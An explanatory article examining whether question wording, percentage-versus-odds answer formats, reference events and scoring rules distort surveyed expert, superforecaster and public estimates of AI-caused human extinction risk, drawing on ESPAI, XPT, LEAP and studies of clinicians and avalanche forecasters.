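# Do question wording and answer format distort experts' estimates of human extinction risk?

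## How do surveys put a number on extinction, and what can distort it?

Most published estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will wipe out humanity are opinions, because the event has never happened and nobody can calculate its probability from past cases. Researchers ask people for a probability, in a survey or a forecasting tournament, and usually report the median, the answer with half the group above it and half below. *Elicitation* is the procedure that gets a person to state a probability. Members of the public give very different answers under different procedures. But the figures that influence policy debate tend to come from AI researchers, specialists in catastrophic risk and people with a record of accurate forecasting, and it is much less clear how much the procedure affects their answers.

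Suppose an AI researcher is filling in a survey and has to estimate the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The researcher knows some of the arguments, finds them neither silly nor convincing, and thinks extinction is unlikely but wouldn't rule it out. Answers of 5%, 1% and 1 in 10,000 all fit that view about equally well, although the largest is 500 times the smallest.

The form of the question then narrows the choice. An empty box followed by a percent sign suggests a whole number from 0 to 100, and the smallest of those above zero is 1. A box after the words "1 in" invites answers like 1,000 or a million. Wording such as "extinction or something similarly bad" widens the event being estimated. The same opinion can therefore be recorded as 5% or as 0.1%. An *elicitation artifact* is the part of an answer that comes from how the question was asked rather than from what the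 person believes about the event. Even careful respondents can produce one, since someone with a vague belief may have no exact figure for the form to distort, and the form then helps create the figure.

### Six effects

A *wording effect*, which many papers call a framing effect, is a change in answers when researchers describe the same event, or a logically nested one, in different words. For example, a traveller might put the chance that a train "arrives late" at 30% and the chance that it "fails to arrive on time" at 40%. Some differences are reasonable, since extinction within 100 years should get a lower probability than extinction ever. A difference is suspicious when both wordings describe the same event, or when the narrower event gets the higher probability.

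A *format effect* occurs when people answer the same question differently depending on the units or scale of the reply. For example, a driver who says "1%" when asked for the percentage chance of a crash on today's trip might say "1 in 100,000" when asked to complete the phrase "1 in". Percentages work well for everyday uncertainty, such as whether it will rain tomorrow, but are awkward for rare events because respondents have to count zeros after the decimal point.

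Some respondents give a *fifty-fifty answer*, using 50% to mean "I don't know" rather than that the event is as likely as not. For example, a person asked whether a stranger is left-handed may say "fifty-fifty" while knowing that most people are right-handed. In a survey about extinction, a few such answers can raise the mean considerably, and enough of them will move the median too.

Listing causes or outcomes in a question also affects estimates in two ways. In an *unpacking effect*, people judge an event more likely when the question spells out its component causes or cases. A couple who see a 30% chance of a big repair bill this year may say 50% once a friend has mentioned the roof, boiler, drains and wiring. In a *partition effect*, people's estimates shift towards an equal probability for each listed outcome. A football fan who knows little about two teams may give the home side a one-half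 chance of winning if the choices are "win" and "not win", but nearer a third if they are "win", "draw" and "lose".

*Anchoring* occurs when a number someone has already seen shifts their own estimate towards it. For example, a buyer may offer more for a second-hand bicycle because the seller first named a high price. Extinction surveys can deliberately supply such numbers through *reference events*, which are events of known probability, such as death by lightning, shown to respondents for comparison. These may help respondents understand small probabilities, but they may also just give them a small number to copy.

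If a person believes the risk is 1 in 100,000, their estimate has far more room to err upward than downward, so answering in whole percentages, choosing 50% to mean "I don't know" and dividing probability equally among the listed outcomes all raise it. Comparing extinction with very rare events lowers it. These effects do not cancel out neatly, so a survey that combines several of them can overstate or understate what respondents believe.

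### What a difference between two forms proves

In the standard test, researchers divide respondents at random, give each group a different form of a question about the same event, and compare the answers. Random division makes the groups' average beliefs the same, apart from chance. If *b* is that average belief and the two forms produce artifacts *a*₁ and *a*₂, the groups' average answers are *b* + *a*₁ and *b* + *a*₂, and the difference between them is *a*₁ − *a*₂. If that difference is clearly not zero, at least one form has produced an artifact. But because *b* cancels out, researchers can't tell from the difference which form came closer to what people believe.

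If one group answers 5% and the other 0.1%, people may believe 5% and the second form lowered their answers, they may believe 0.1% and the first form raised them, or they may believe something like 1% and both forms distorted their answers. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. Katja Grace, who leads the main survey of AI researchers, makes this point in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the public's enormous shift between percentages and odds. Even if the shift turned out to be real and widespread, she writes, that wouldn't settle whether the lower answers were more reliable.

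Agreement between versions of a question is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears, because the versions may all distort answers in the same way. For example, three wordings that all ask for a percentage could produce identical medians that are all too high.

Researchers can compare question forms about weather or elections by waiting to see which form gave the more accurate forecasts. For extinction by 2100, that check would come too late to be useful, and if extinction happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Accuracy is also a separate matter from artifacts, because a question form might capture an expert's belief faithfully even if the belief is wrong.

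Comparisons without random assignment provide much weaker evidence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll of the audience at a Harvard University event, which used a question adapted from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The audience picked from ranges, whereas the AI researchers had typed a number. Before the event, the audience's median answer fell in the 40–60% range, compared with a median of 5% among the AI researchers. The ranges may have contributed to this gap, but the audience had also chosen to attend, the two populations differed, the Harvard question contained an extra condition about "unimpeded" development, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys. The paper mentions all of these as likely contributors, and its data can't separate their effects.

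### Where the expert numbers come from

Three projects supply most of the evidence on experts, and they differ in whom they ask and what they reward.

AI Impacts, a research project that Grace leads, runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). The survey had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. For the 2023 wave, the team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone whose contact details it could find among recent authors at five leading AI conferences and one journal, and 15% responded. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, so that worried researchers would have no special reason to accept. AI Impacts says it paid respondents $50 to raise the response rate. The payment did not depend on the accuracy of their answers.

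ESPAI respondents typed their probabilities as percentages. Nearly all of them were asked about extinction in two ways. One question, set out in *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, listed five possible long-run outcomes and gave extinction as the example of "extremely bad". The other asked about extinction directly, but also counted "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. This direct question had three wordings, assigned at random. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues explain in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they gave variations of a question to random subsets of respondents to measure framing effects and reduce their influence. ESPAI is therefore an experiment on how wording affects experts' answers, but it cannot show how those experts would have answered in odds, because all three wordings asked for a percentage.

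Grace and colleagues caution that the respondents are experts in AI research, not AI forecasting, and may lack general forecasting skill. Only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

AI Impacts has since published another wave, conducted in 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes it as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, though the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023. The questions have stayed almost the same across waves, which helps track opinion but also means that an artifact built into a question in 2016 could still be there.

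The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a much more demanding exercise. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran it from June to October 2022. According to the institute's report, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants were 80 *superforecasters*, people selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts. Some of the experts were *domain experts*, who specialized in the risk under discussion, such as AI, biosecurity or nuclear war. Analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history. Participants then made forecasts, explained their reasons in writing and argued with one another over four stages.

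The experts differed from a random sample of specialists. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that gives extinction risk a high priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Roughly half the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Such selection can shift a group's median estimate even if the question wording and answer format have no effect.

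The Forecasting Research Institute could hardly hold back prize money until 2100. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes how it instead tried out bonuses for persuasive reasoning and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts. These bonuses give people a reason to think hard, but they do little to correct a bias that all participants share. If the percent scale has pushed everyone's answer up, the prediction bonus goes to whoever best predicts the inflated number.

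The median expert in the XPT gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% (about 1 in 33) among AI domain experts and 0.38% (about 1 in 260) among superforecasters. The 0.38% median shows that some superforecasters entered fractions of a percent, so the scale did not confine them to whole numbers. They might still have given lower estimates if the form had asked for odds.

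Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the results, that four months of argument barely narrowed the gap between the two sides. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views as the prospect of being proved wrong grew more distant. If so, much of the disagreement reflects differences in belief, which a better answer format would not remove.

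The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), from the same institute, has surveyed its members monthly since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe 339 experts: highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The organisers sought people whom policymakers would be likely to consult. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with roughly 15 minutes for ESPAI, and explained their forecasts in writing. Those three surveys covered AI progress, scientific discovery and the adoption of AI. LEAP matters here mainly because superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions as the experts. They were still doing so in spring 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*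 (2026) compared all three groups.

LEAP respondents answer in different units depending on the question. They give a probability when asked whether AI will help to solve a famous mathematical problem by 2040. When asked to forecast a quantity, such as the share of American working hours that AI will assist in 2030, they give three values: a low one that the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, a middle one that it has an even chance of exceeding, and a high one that it has a 25% chance of exceeding. An answer of "18%" to the question about working hours is a share of those hours, not a probability.

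Even professionals can easily confuse these units. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A critic commenting on the post *Introducing LEAP* (2025) pointed out that respondents had predicted what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose the "rapid" description as the best match, rather than giving probabilities. The institute corrected the body of its report, where the same 23% now refers to that predicted share.

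### Are experts exposed to the same effects?

One could infer from the public's behaviour that experts, being human, share the public's distortions. The most striking evidence for this is a survey in which members of the public gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when they answered in odds, after seeing examples of rare events, than when they answered in percentages. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked whether high expert estimates of AI risk might be a similar artifact, and remarked that "being an AI expert does not make one immune to anchoring bias". Even if experts were a hundred times less sensitive to the format than the public, their estimates would still shift by a factor of about ten thousand.

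Knowledge and practice may instead protect people from these distortions. An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity, argued that most of the tournament's experts already had considered views, so the way the question was asked affected their estimates less, and that superforecasters handle probabilities more fluently than the educated public. Both arguments are plausible, but each has a weakness. Experts may have formed their views in conversations that used percentages, in which case the format could have distorted those views before the survey. Superforecasters earned their title mostly on questions that resolved within two years, and skill at distinguishing 60% from 70% may not help much in distinguishing 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000.

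The two inferences predict different results. If experts fully share the public's distortions, the estimates of experts randomly assigned one of two forms of a question should differ by about as much as the public's do. If expertise protects them, the difference should be smaller, especially among experts with the relevant kind of practice. Expertise might also protect against some effects and not others. For example, a statistician who would never write 50% to mean "no idea" could still give a higher estimate after reading a list of possible causes of extinction.

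## What happened when the public answered in odds instead of percentages?

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a public survey alongside the XPT to compare ordinary people's forecasts with those of superforecasters and experts. "The public" here means the people it recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. According to the institute's report, there were 912 of them, all college graduates. Williams, who wrote up some of the tournament's results for the institute, notes that they came largely from the UK and the US.

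When the public first answered in percentages, their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, and their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, recalls in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024) that he first wondered whether the tournament had taught anyone anything, since random people on the internet gave such similar answers.

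*Public Opinion about Existential Risk* also reports the 5% figure, from a separate survey of 395 people in the United States recruited through the online marketplace MTurk. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500. The last two figures fit together well, since a steady risk of 5% per century comes to about 23% over five centuries. The respondents were also fairly confident in their answers, so 5% looked like a stable public opinion.

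The institute then surveyed its own respondents again, first showing them ten reference events with their probabilities. The three quoted in the report were a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then gave their estimate of the risk in question as a "1-in-X" chance by filling in X.

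| Event by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median in "1 in X", with reference events | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Estimates of the risk of catastrophe were also much lower. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period.

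When respondents answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, about 15,000 times a given person's chance of dying by lightning. In odds, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 50 times less likely than death by lightning. With a world population of about 8 billion, the expected number of deaths falls from 400 million to about 530. A few eccentric answers can't explain the drop, because at least half the respondents gave odds of 1 in 15 million or lower.

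The ratio of the median for AI extinction to the median for all extinction hardly changed, from two fifths in the first survey to half in the second. Ratios of medians are a crude guide to what individuals think, but these suggest that respondents had some idea of AI's share of the risk and very little idea of how large the total risk is.

Commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, an employee wrote that the team had considered many framing effects when designing the tournament but had spent little time on this one. The employee added that the size of the effect surprised them all. When Karger gave his interview, the institute had not yet tried the same change on superforecasters or experts.

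### What changed between the two surveys

Karger says the same people gave both sets of answers, and the institute's report also describes the answers as coming from "the same sample". So this was a before-and-after comparison without random assignment.

Because the same people were asked twice, a difference between two populations cannot explain the drop, unless those who answered the follow-up were an unusual part of the original sample. Repetition also tends to make people consistent. Someone who remembered saying 5%, and meant it, could have written "1 in 20".

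But everyone answered in percentages first. Being asked the same question again, with a list of very rare events, may have suggested to people that their first answers were too high. Respondents who wanted to oblige would then have lowered their estimates without changing their beliefs. A second group that answered in odds from the start would have shown how much this affected the estimates.

The follow-up also made several changes at once. It replaced percentages with odds, added examples where there had been none, and made some of those examples extremely improbable. Any of these changes could explain most of the drop, and the two medians cannot show which.

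Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about how much the examples contributed to the drop. One thought that a list full of tiny probabilities would influence answers more than the change of units. Another expected the drop to persist with hardly any examples, because people mostly see odds used for long shots such as lotteries, and percentages for things like elections, where the chances usually lie between 5% and 95%. That reader added that 0.1% feels like a low estimate of extinction risk while "1 in a thousand" feels like a high one, although the two are equal.

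The first reader suggested an experiment that could separate the two explanations. One group would see the rare events as percentages, with death by lightning at 0.0003% and a newborn becoming president at 0.00001%. The other would see odds, but only for fairly common events: 1 in 6 for a particular face of a die, 1 in 9 for a shared birthday among ten people, and 1 in 100 for dying in a car accident. If the rare examples caused the drop, the first group should give tiny estimates and the second should stay somewhere near the original 5%. If the units caused it, the second group should give the tiny estimates instead. Measuring the size of each effect would also require groups who saw no examples, since even the numbers for common events might influence people's estimates.

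### A shorter list of examples

The institute tested one of these elements, the list. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger explains that the obvious objection to the odds result was that the list had anchored people. The team therefore asked the public again, using a list without the smallest probabilities. Several respondents again chose the lowest number listed.

Karger says only that "several" people changed their answers, which could be a small minority of the sample. But the list seems to have largely determined what those people answered. They moved to whatever example was now at the bottom, even though removing an example about, say, American presidents gave them no information about AI or human extinction.

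Anchoring may explain this result. Perhaps the respondents had no number of their own, so they took one they could see. But anchoring usually moves people's answers only part of the way towards a number, and these respondents chose the lowest entry in the list. A general pull from all the numbers shown would not obviously produce that.

A more favourable reading is that the examples corrected a poor grasp of small probabilities. Karger suspects that many people who give a low probability don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000, because everyday events are rarely so unlikely. With a few known cases for comparison, they can work out where their belief belongs on the scale.

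Karger demonstrated this on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, by asking for the chance that a given person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting. He suggested answers from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, and she guessed it was lower than 1 in a million. He then told her that the chance of dying from lightning is 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that allergic reactions to stings probably kill more people than lightning does, and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the correct figure is around 1 in 50,000.

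Her first guess was too low by a factor of at least 20 and her second by a factor of 1.4. The reference event raised her estimate, so examples of rare events do not always push answers down. Her second guess went well past the lightning figure, so she was using it as a comparison and not simply being pulled towards it. But she knew something about both stings and lightning, and could say which was more dangerous. It is much harder to say whether human extinction is more or less likely than a random baby becoming president. Karger concluded only that the extra information had helped in this case and might not help on average.

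The idea that the examples corrected people's estimates also fits poorly with the people who chose the bottom of both lists. Someone who used the examples to judge that extinction falls between a lightning strike and becoming president has no reason to change their mind when the president example is removed. If the blank still accepted any number, someone who thought 1 in 10 million was about right could have written it in.

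Those respondents may instead have chosen the lowest entry to say that extinction was very unlikely, and less likely than anything else mentioned. Karger considers this possible, but says they may also have been badly miscalibrated and he isn't sure how to interpret their answers. If they meant only "very unlikely", they ranked extinction below the other events without estimating its probability, and the 1 in 15 million figure partly reflects which events the institute happened to list.

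People can also use percentages to express an attitude. Karger's example is Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection regulator. In his retelling, she was asked on a *New York Times* podcast for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, and said that she had to be an optimist and would lean towards the lower end. Asked whether that meant zero, she replied, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%."

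Her optimistic figure of 15% is five times the 3% median of the AI experts in the XPT. She may have meant it literally, and it would be optimistic among people who say 50%. Karger takes it as a sign that very smart people can be miscalibrated about improbable events. On a scale from 0 to 100, 15 is a fairly small number, and it may have seemed a natural way to express mild concern. Someone who wrote 5% in the public survey could have been doing the same.

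Williams points out that the public survey did not collect respondents' reasons, so nobody can check these interpretations against them. Some people may have learned how small a one-in-a-million chance is while others just copied the last number on the list, and a median does not separate the two groups.

### Is the lower figure more accurate?

The extra information people saw before answering in odds was about lightning, coins and presidents, so it could not make their beliefs about extinction better informed. It could help them express those beliefs as numbers, but a list that runs down to 1 in 10 million may also have pushed their answers too low.

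The public sample also estimated the year in which humans would go extinct, and Williams reports a median answer of 2500. If that means a 50% chance of extinction by 2500, and the risk is the same every year, then the chance of extinction by 2100 is about 11%. That is about twice the percentage answer and more than a million times the odds answer of 1 in 15 million. At the yearly risk implied by the odds answer, the chance of extinction would take about 800 million years to reach 50%.

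The answers in years don't show that the 5% was right, because they look unreliable too. One reader of Williams's post suggested that people had imagined an extinction scenario and written down when it might happen, without considering how likely it was. The same respondents gave a median of 9 billion for the number of people still to be born. Williams judges that too low even if humanity does end in 2500. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, the world would reach 9 billion more births by the early 2090s. Nine billion is also close to the number of people alive today, so some respondents may have been thinking of the current population instead of future births. The respondents do not seem to have had one settled view of humanity's future that some formats captured and others distorted.

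Waiting would not settle which forecast is better either. If humans are still here in 2100, the probability of that outcome will have been almost 1 under a forecast of 1 in 15 million and 0.95 under a forecast of 5%. Survival would favour the lower forecast by a factor of only about 1.05, although the two forecasts differ by a factor of 750,000. Karger says in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris that when no very rare events happen, people who said 1% and people who said one in a million look equally good.

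Researchers can, however, test question formats on rare events whose frequency is known. They can ask people for the chance of dying by lightning or under a falling fridge, vary the units and examples in the question, and see which version produces answers closest to the recorded rates. At the time of the interview, Karger's collaborator Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on forecasts of low and medium probabilities. With answers from a few hundred people, some formats were producing more accurate forecasts than others, but Karger did not know whether that pattern would last. He expected reference events spread across the whole range of probabilities to help, but called this a prior belief.

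Even if one answer format clearly worked best for estimating lightning deaths, it might not be the best one for extinction. Last year's records are a good guide to how many people lightning will kill this year, but extinction has no such record. Karger proposes working up to extinction in stages, for example by asking for the chance that lightning will kill a random person fifty years from now. Past records still help with that question, but forecasters also have to allow for fifty years of technological change.

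## Would experts and superforecasters shift with the answer format too?

Researchers could test this directly by asking a random half of a group of experts for a percentage and the other half for odds. In September 2024 Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the institute had not repeated the odds experiment with superforecasters or domain experts, though it might do so later. The institute does not appear to have published such a test since.

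The organisers already knew that small probabilities were a problem. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal published three months before the XPT began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned that people tend to ignore a near-zero probability until someone asks about it, and then give it too much weight. If so, asking about extinction raises the answer whatever the units, and comparing two formats wouldn't reveal this. The proposal recommended giving forecasters practice with probabilities below 1%. Karger later listed the choice of scale and use of reference events among his own criticisms of the tournament, which had "largely papered over" such questions.

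*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) describes what the institute planned to study after the tournament. It wanted to test whether top forecasters, given good incentives, contradict themselves when they judge very small probabilities, and whether their judgments are accurate in simulated worlds where researchers know the right answer. Pavel Atanasov's experiment on question formats is the nearest thing to a follow-up. Its results don't appear to be public yet, and Karger didn't say whether any experts took part, so even a clear result might not show how experts respond.

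New expert estimates are still being given as percentages. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the LEAP survey of May and June 2026, which asked for the probability that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put this at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and at 1% and 10% if it progresses rapidly. LEAP's experts are therefore willing to go below 1%, but it is unknown how low they would have gone if asked for odds.

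### How much smaller is "smaller"?

The argument about experts began in the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT results. An employee expected the answer format to affect experts and superforecasters less than the public, because experts have considered views and superforecasters are fluent in probability. A critic posting as titotal agreed but thought this settled very little.

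The public's estimates had fallen by nearly six orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If switching to odds lowered superforecasters' estimates by three orders of magnitude and experts' by four, titotal wrote, everything the employee had said would be true, but the risk estimates would still change enormously. People often cite AI experts' median estimate of 2% as a reason to take the risk seriously. After a thousandfold drop, titotal pointed out, that median would be 1 in 50,000.

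Titotal's example would reverse the order of the XPT medians for extinction caused by AI. Dividing the AI experts' 3% by 10,000 gives about 1 in 330,000, while dividing the superforecasters' 0.38% by 1,000 gives about 1 in 260,000. The experts' estimate starts out about eight times higher than the superforecasters' and ends up slightly lower. Titotal was illustrating how wide a range of effects the word "smaller" allows and had no evidence for those particular factors. But the example shows that a format effect could distort comparisons between groups, as well as the overall level, if one group is more sensitive to it.

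The tournament's own forecasts give the employee some support. Superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of AI causing extinction was 0.0001%, or 1 in a million, by 2030 and 0.03% by 2050. They could have given a figure as small for 2100 as they did for 2030, but their median for 2100 was 3,800 times as large. The AI experts' median for 2030 was 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000, so they too could use the bottom of the percentage scale.

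This makes it hard to believe that superforecasters wrote 0.38% only because a percentage box discouraged smaller answers, but it doesn't rule out a more modest effect. "One in a million" can be a figure of speech for "practically never", and a forecaster who sees three dates together may spread the answers out to show that the risk grows. If the form had asked for odds, superforecasters could still have answered 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 20,000 instead of 0.38%.

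The XPT's background material on AI extinction also showed participants seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. The public's second survey had instead shown people a list of rare accidents, with odds as low as 1 in 10 million. If that list can lower estimates, a list of worried forecasts may keep them higher than they would otherwise be. Any such effect was limited, since at least half of the AI experts and half of the superforecasters finished below 5%, but nobody knows what they would have said without the list.

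### Psychologists, psychiatrists and avalanche forecasters

Forensic mental health provides better evidence that answer formats can shift professionals' estimates. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, showed forensic psychologists and psychiatrists summaries of real cases and asked how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of leaving hospital. The clinicians gave lower probabilities when the response scale had more options for small probabilities. Instruction in making such judgments did not remove the effect, and neither did asking for frequencies, such as "10 out of 100", instead of percentages.

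On average, clinicians gave lower estimates on a frequency scale than on a percentage scale. Yet when two clinicians gave the same estimate, the one who had written "10 out of 100" tended to regard the patient as more dangerous than the one who had written "10%". When the researchers supplied the number, clinicians likewise perceived much more risk in a patient described as having a "2 out of 10" chance of violence than in one with a 20% chance. Slovic and colleagues attributed this to the frightening images that frequencies evoke, with "2 out of 10" suggesting two actual people committing assaults.

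These two findings are compatible. A clinician may start with a level of concern and look for a number to match it. If every number sounds worse as a frequency, a smaller frequency will express the same concern. The same could happen with extinction if "1 in 100" makes an expert imagine a hundred worlds, with humanity dying out in one of them, while "1%" just looks like a small number. The expert could then give a lower answer in odds without being any less worried.

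The difference also affected decisions. According to *Communicating Violence Risk* (2002), a follow-up to the original research, clinicians were more likely to keep a patient in hospital after reading "20 out of 100 patients" than after reading "20% likely". Turtl, a software company that describes the experiment in its marketing, says twice as many clinicians refused to discharge the patient. This figure is second-hand and measures decisions, so we can't use it to calculate how much experts would change a probability estimate.

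The clinicians were judging cases within their own profession, so expertise in a subject is evidently not enough to remove format effects. Instruction didn't remove them either, which counts against the idea that some training in probability would solve the problem, though a short lesson is much less than a superforecaster's years of practice. These results do less to weaken the employee's other argument, about considered views, because a clinician reading a new case has to produce an estimate on the spot, whereas an AI researcher may have settled on 5% years ago.

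The size of the effect is harder to generalize to extinction estimates. With violence risks around 10% or 20%, even a large change of opinion stays within one or two orders of magnitude, while estimates of extinction risk could shift by five or six. On the other hand, the clinicians chose from a set of answers, which probably influenced their sense of a normal answer more than an empty box would have.

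In a more recent study in Scotland, *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025), people put numbers on the words used in avalanche warnings. Of those who rely on the warnings, 54% took "likely" to mean a chance of 50% or less when they answered in frequencies, compared with 18% when they gave a percentage chance and 16% when they rated their certainty from 0 to 100. Answers also varied more when given as frequencies.

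Of the professional forecasters who answered in frequencies, 53% put "likely" at 50% or less, almost exactly the same share as among the users. This suggests that forecasters and users interpreted the word similarly when both used that format. But the comparison does not show whether the forecasters' answers would have been higher in percentages, and the study calls for research on this.

Neither of these studies supplied a list of rare events like the one in the public extinction survey, so units can affect answers without such a list. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* reports a larger test of this among ordinary people, in which 2,500 participants estimated the risk of death from the disease for five fictional people. Some answered in percentages, others as "x in 100" or "x in 1000". The average estimates differed between all three formats for every fictional person, even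 though a percentage and "x in 100" call for the same number. For the person with the largest effect, the format accounted for about 14% of the variation in answers. That effect is substantial, but it isn't comparable to a drop from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

### Why scoring doesn't correct the fault

Forecasting tournaments usually reward accuracy, which ought to teach people to ignore an unhelpful answer format, but the usual rewards are too weak to do this when probabilities are very small.

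The common scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. An event counts as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives probability *p* to an event that does not occur, the penalty is *p*². (Some versions, including the one in the 2022 proposal by Karger and colleagues, double it, which doesn't affect comparisons.) Under a logarithmic rule, the penalty is −ln(1 − *p*) if the event does not occur and −ln(*p*) if it does.

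| Forecast | Squared penalty, no event | Squared penalty, event | Log penalty, no event | Log penalty, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.0009 | 0.94 | 0.030 | 3.5 |
| 0.38% | 0.000014 | 0.992 | 0.0038 | 5.6 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000000000001 | 0.999998 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |

Under the squared rule, a forecaster who gives 0.38% to an event that never happens loses 0.000014, and one who gives 1 in a million loses almost nothing. Moving from 60% to 70% on an event that does happen improves the score by 0.07, nearly 5,000 times as much. A forecaster could give 0.38% to each of 1,000 events that have a one-in-a-million chance, see none of them happen, and lose about 0.014 in total, which a single better judgment on an ordinary political question would more than offset. Forecasters can therefore earn an excellent record, and even the title of superforecaster, while overstating very small risks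 by a factor of thousands.

The squared rule also penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally. If a forecaster believes *q* but reports *p*, the expected extra penalty is (*p* − *q*)². Reporting 0.38% when the true probability is 1 in a million adds the same expected penalty as reporting 1 in a million when the true probability is 0.38%, although the second mistake could lead a government to ignore a serious danger.

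For this reason Karger and colleagues recommended switching to logarithmic scoring. Under this rule, the average penalty is about 0.0038 for the first mistake, overstating the risk, and about 0.028 for the second, understating it, which is roughly seven times as large. Someone who gives a probability of zero to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Logarithmic scoring is an improvement for rare events that leave survivors, such as a pandemic or a financial crash, but forecasters need many questions to learn from it. If events with a true probability of 0.38% are independent, a forecaster would need to answer about 260 such questions to expect one of the events to happen.

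No scoring rule works in the ordinary way for extinction itself, because the organisers could score forecasts only if extinction didn't happen. The lowest forecast would then always receive the lowest penalty, so a participant who cared only about the final score would write zero, whatever they believed.

The XPT did not try to score those forecasts against the outcome. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris in their interview that the institute set money aside to reward accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030. For the long-run risks, it asked participants for their own beliefs without a reward, and the headline extinction figures come from those answers. It then paid participants for predicting what superforecasters and experts would say.

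Some evidence suggests that paying people to predict superforecasters' answers improves accuracy. Karger describes an experiment in which 1,500 members of the public answered short-run questions. One group of 500 received no reward for accuracy, another 500 earned money for being close to the truth, and the last 500 earned money for predicting superforecasters' answers. Both rewarded groups did better than the unrewarded one, by about the same amount. But the experiment didn't vary the answer format, so it can't show whether such bonuses would correct an error that the format produces in everyone.

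### How to find out

The public survey changed the units and the examples together, so an experiment on experts would have to vary them separately. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement thought the rare examples mattered more than the units and offered titotal a small bet on the result.

An experiment that could settle the bet needs six randomly assigned groups, three answering in percentages and three in odds. For each format, one group would see no reference events, one would see only fairly common events, and one would see a list that also included very rare ones. Both formats would use the same events, with their probabilities written in the units of the answer. The two surveys of the public differed in both format and examples, since one used percentages with no reference events and the other used odds with very rare ones.

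Researchers would compare the answers as ratios because these effects multiply estimates. If asking for odds alone lowered the typical estimate tenfold and giving examples of rare events alone lowered it a hundredfold, the two together should lower it a thousandfold. A larger drop would mean that each strengthens the other, perhaps because people need both a suitable scale and an idea of what belongs at its low end.

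Such a test wouldn't need a huge sample. Suppose superforecasters' estimates typically differ from the group's centre by a factor of ten. If half of a panel of 80 answered in percentages and half in odds, researchers could measure the effect of the units to within a factor of about three. If the typical spread were a hundredfold, they could measure it to within a factor of about eight. The thousandfold shift that worried titotal would be easy to detect. LEAP, with its 339 experts, could detect much smaller effects by giving half its panel a different answer format in one of its regular surveys.

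The same experiment could test the employee's reasons for expecting a small effect. Researchers would first ask each expert whether they had ever put a number on extinction risk. If having a considered view reduces the effect of answer format, the estimates of experts who had done so should shift less than those of experts who hadn't. But stable estimates could also come from memory, since an expert who has told journalists "3%" can convert that to "1 in 33".

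To learn which format was more accurate, researchers would also have to ask each expert to estimate, in the assigned format, small known risks that are not among the reference events, such as the risk of death from a bee or wasp sting. If superforecasters overstated these risks a hundredfold in percentages but only twofold in odds, that would be a good reason to distrust their percentages for other small probabilities.

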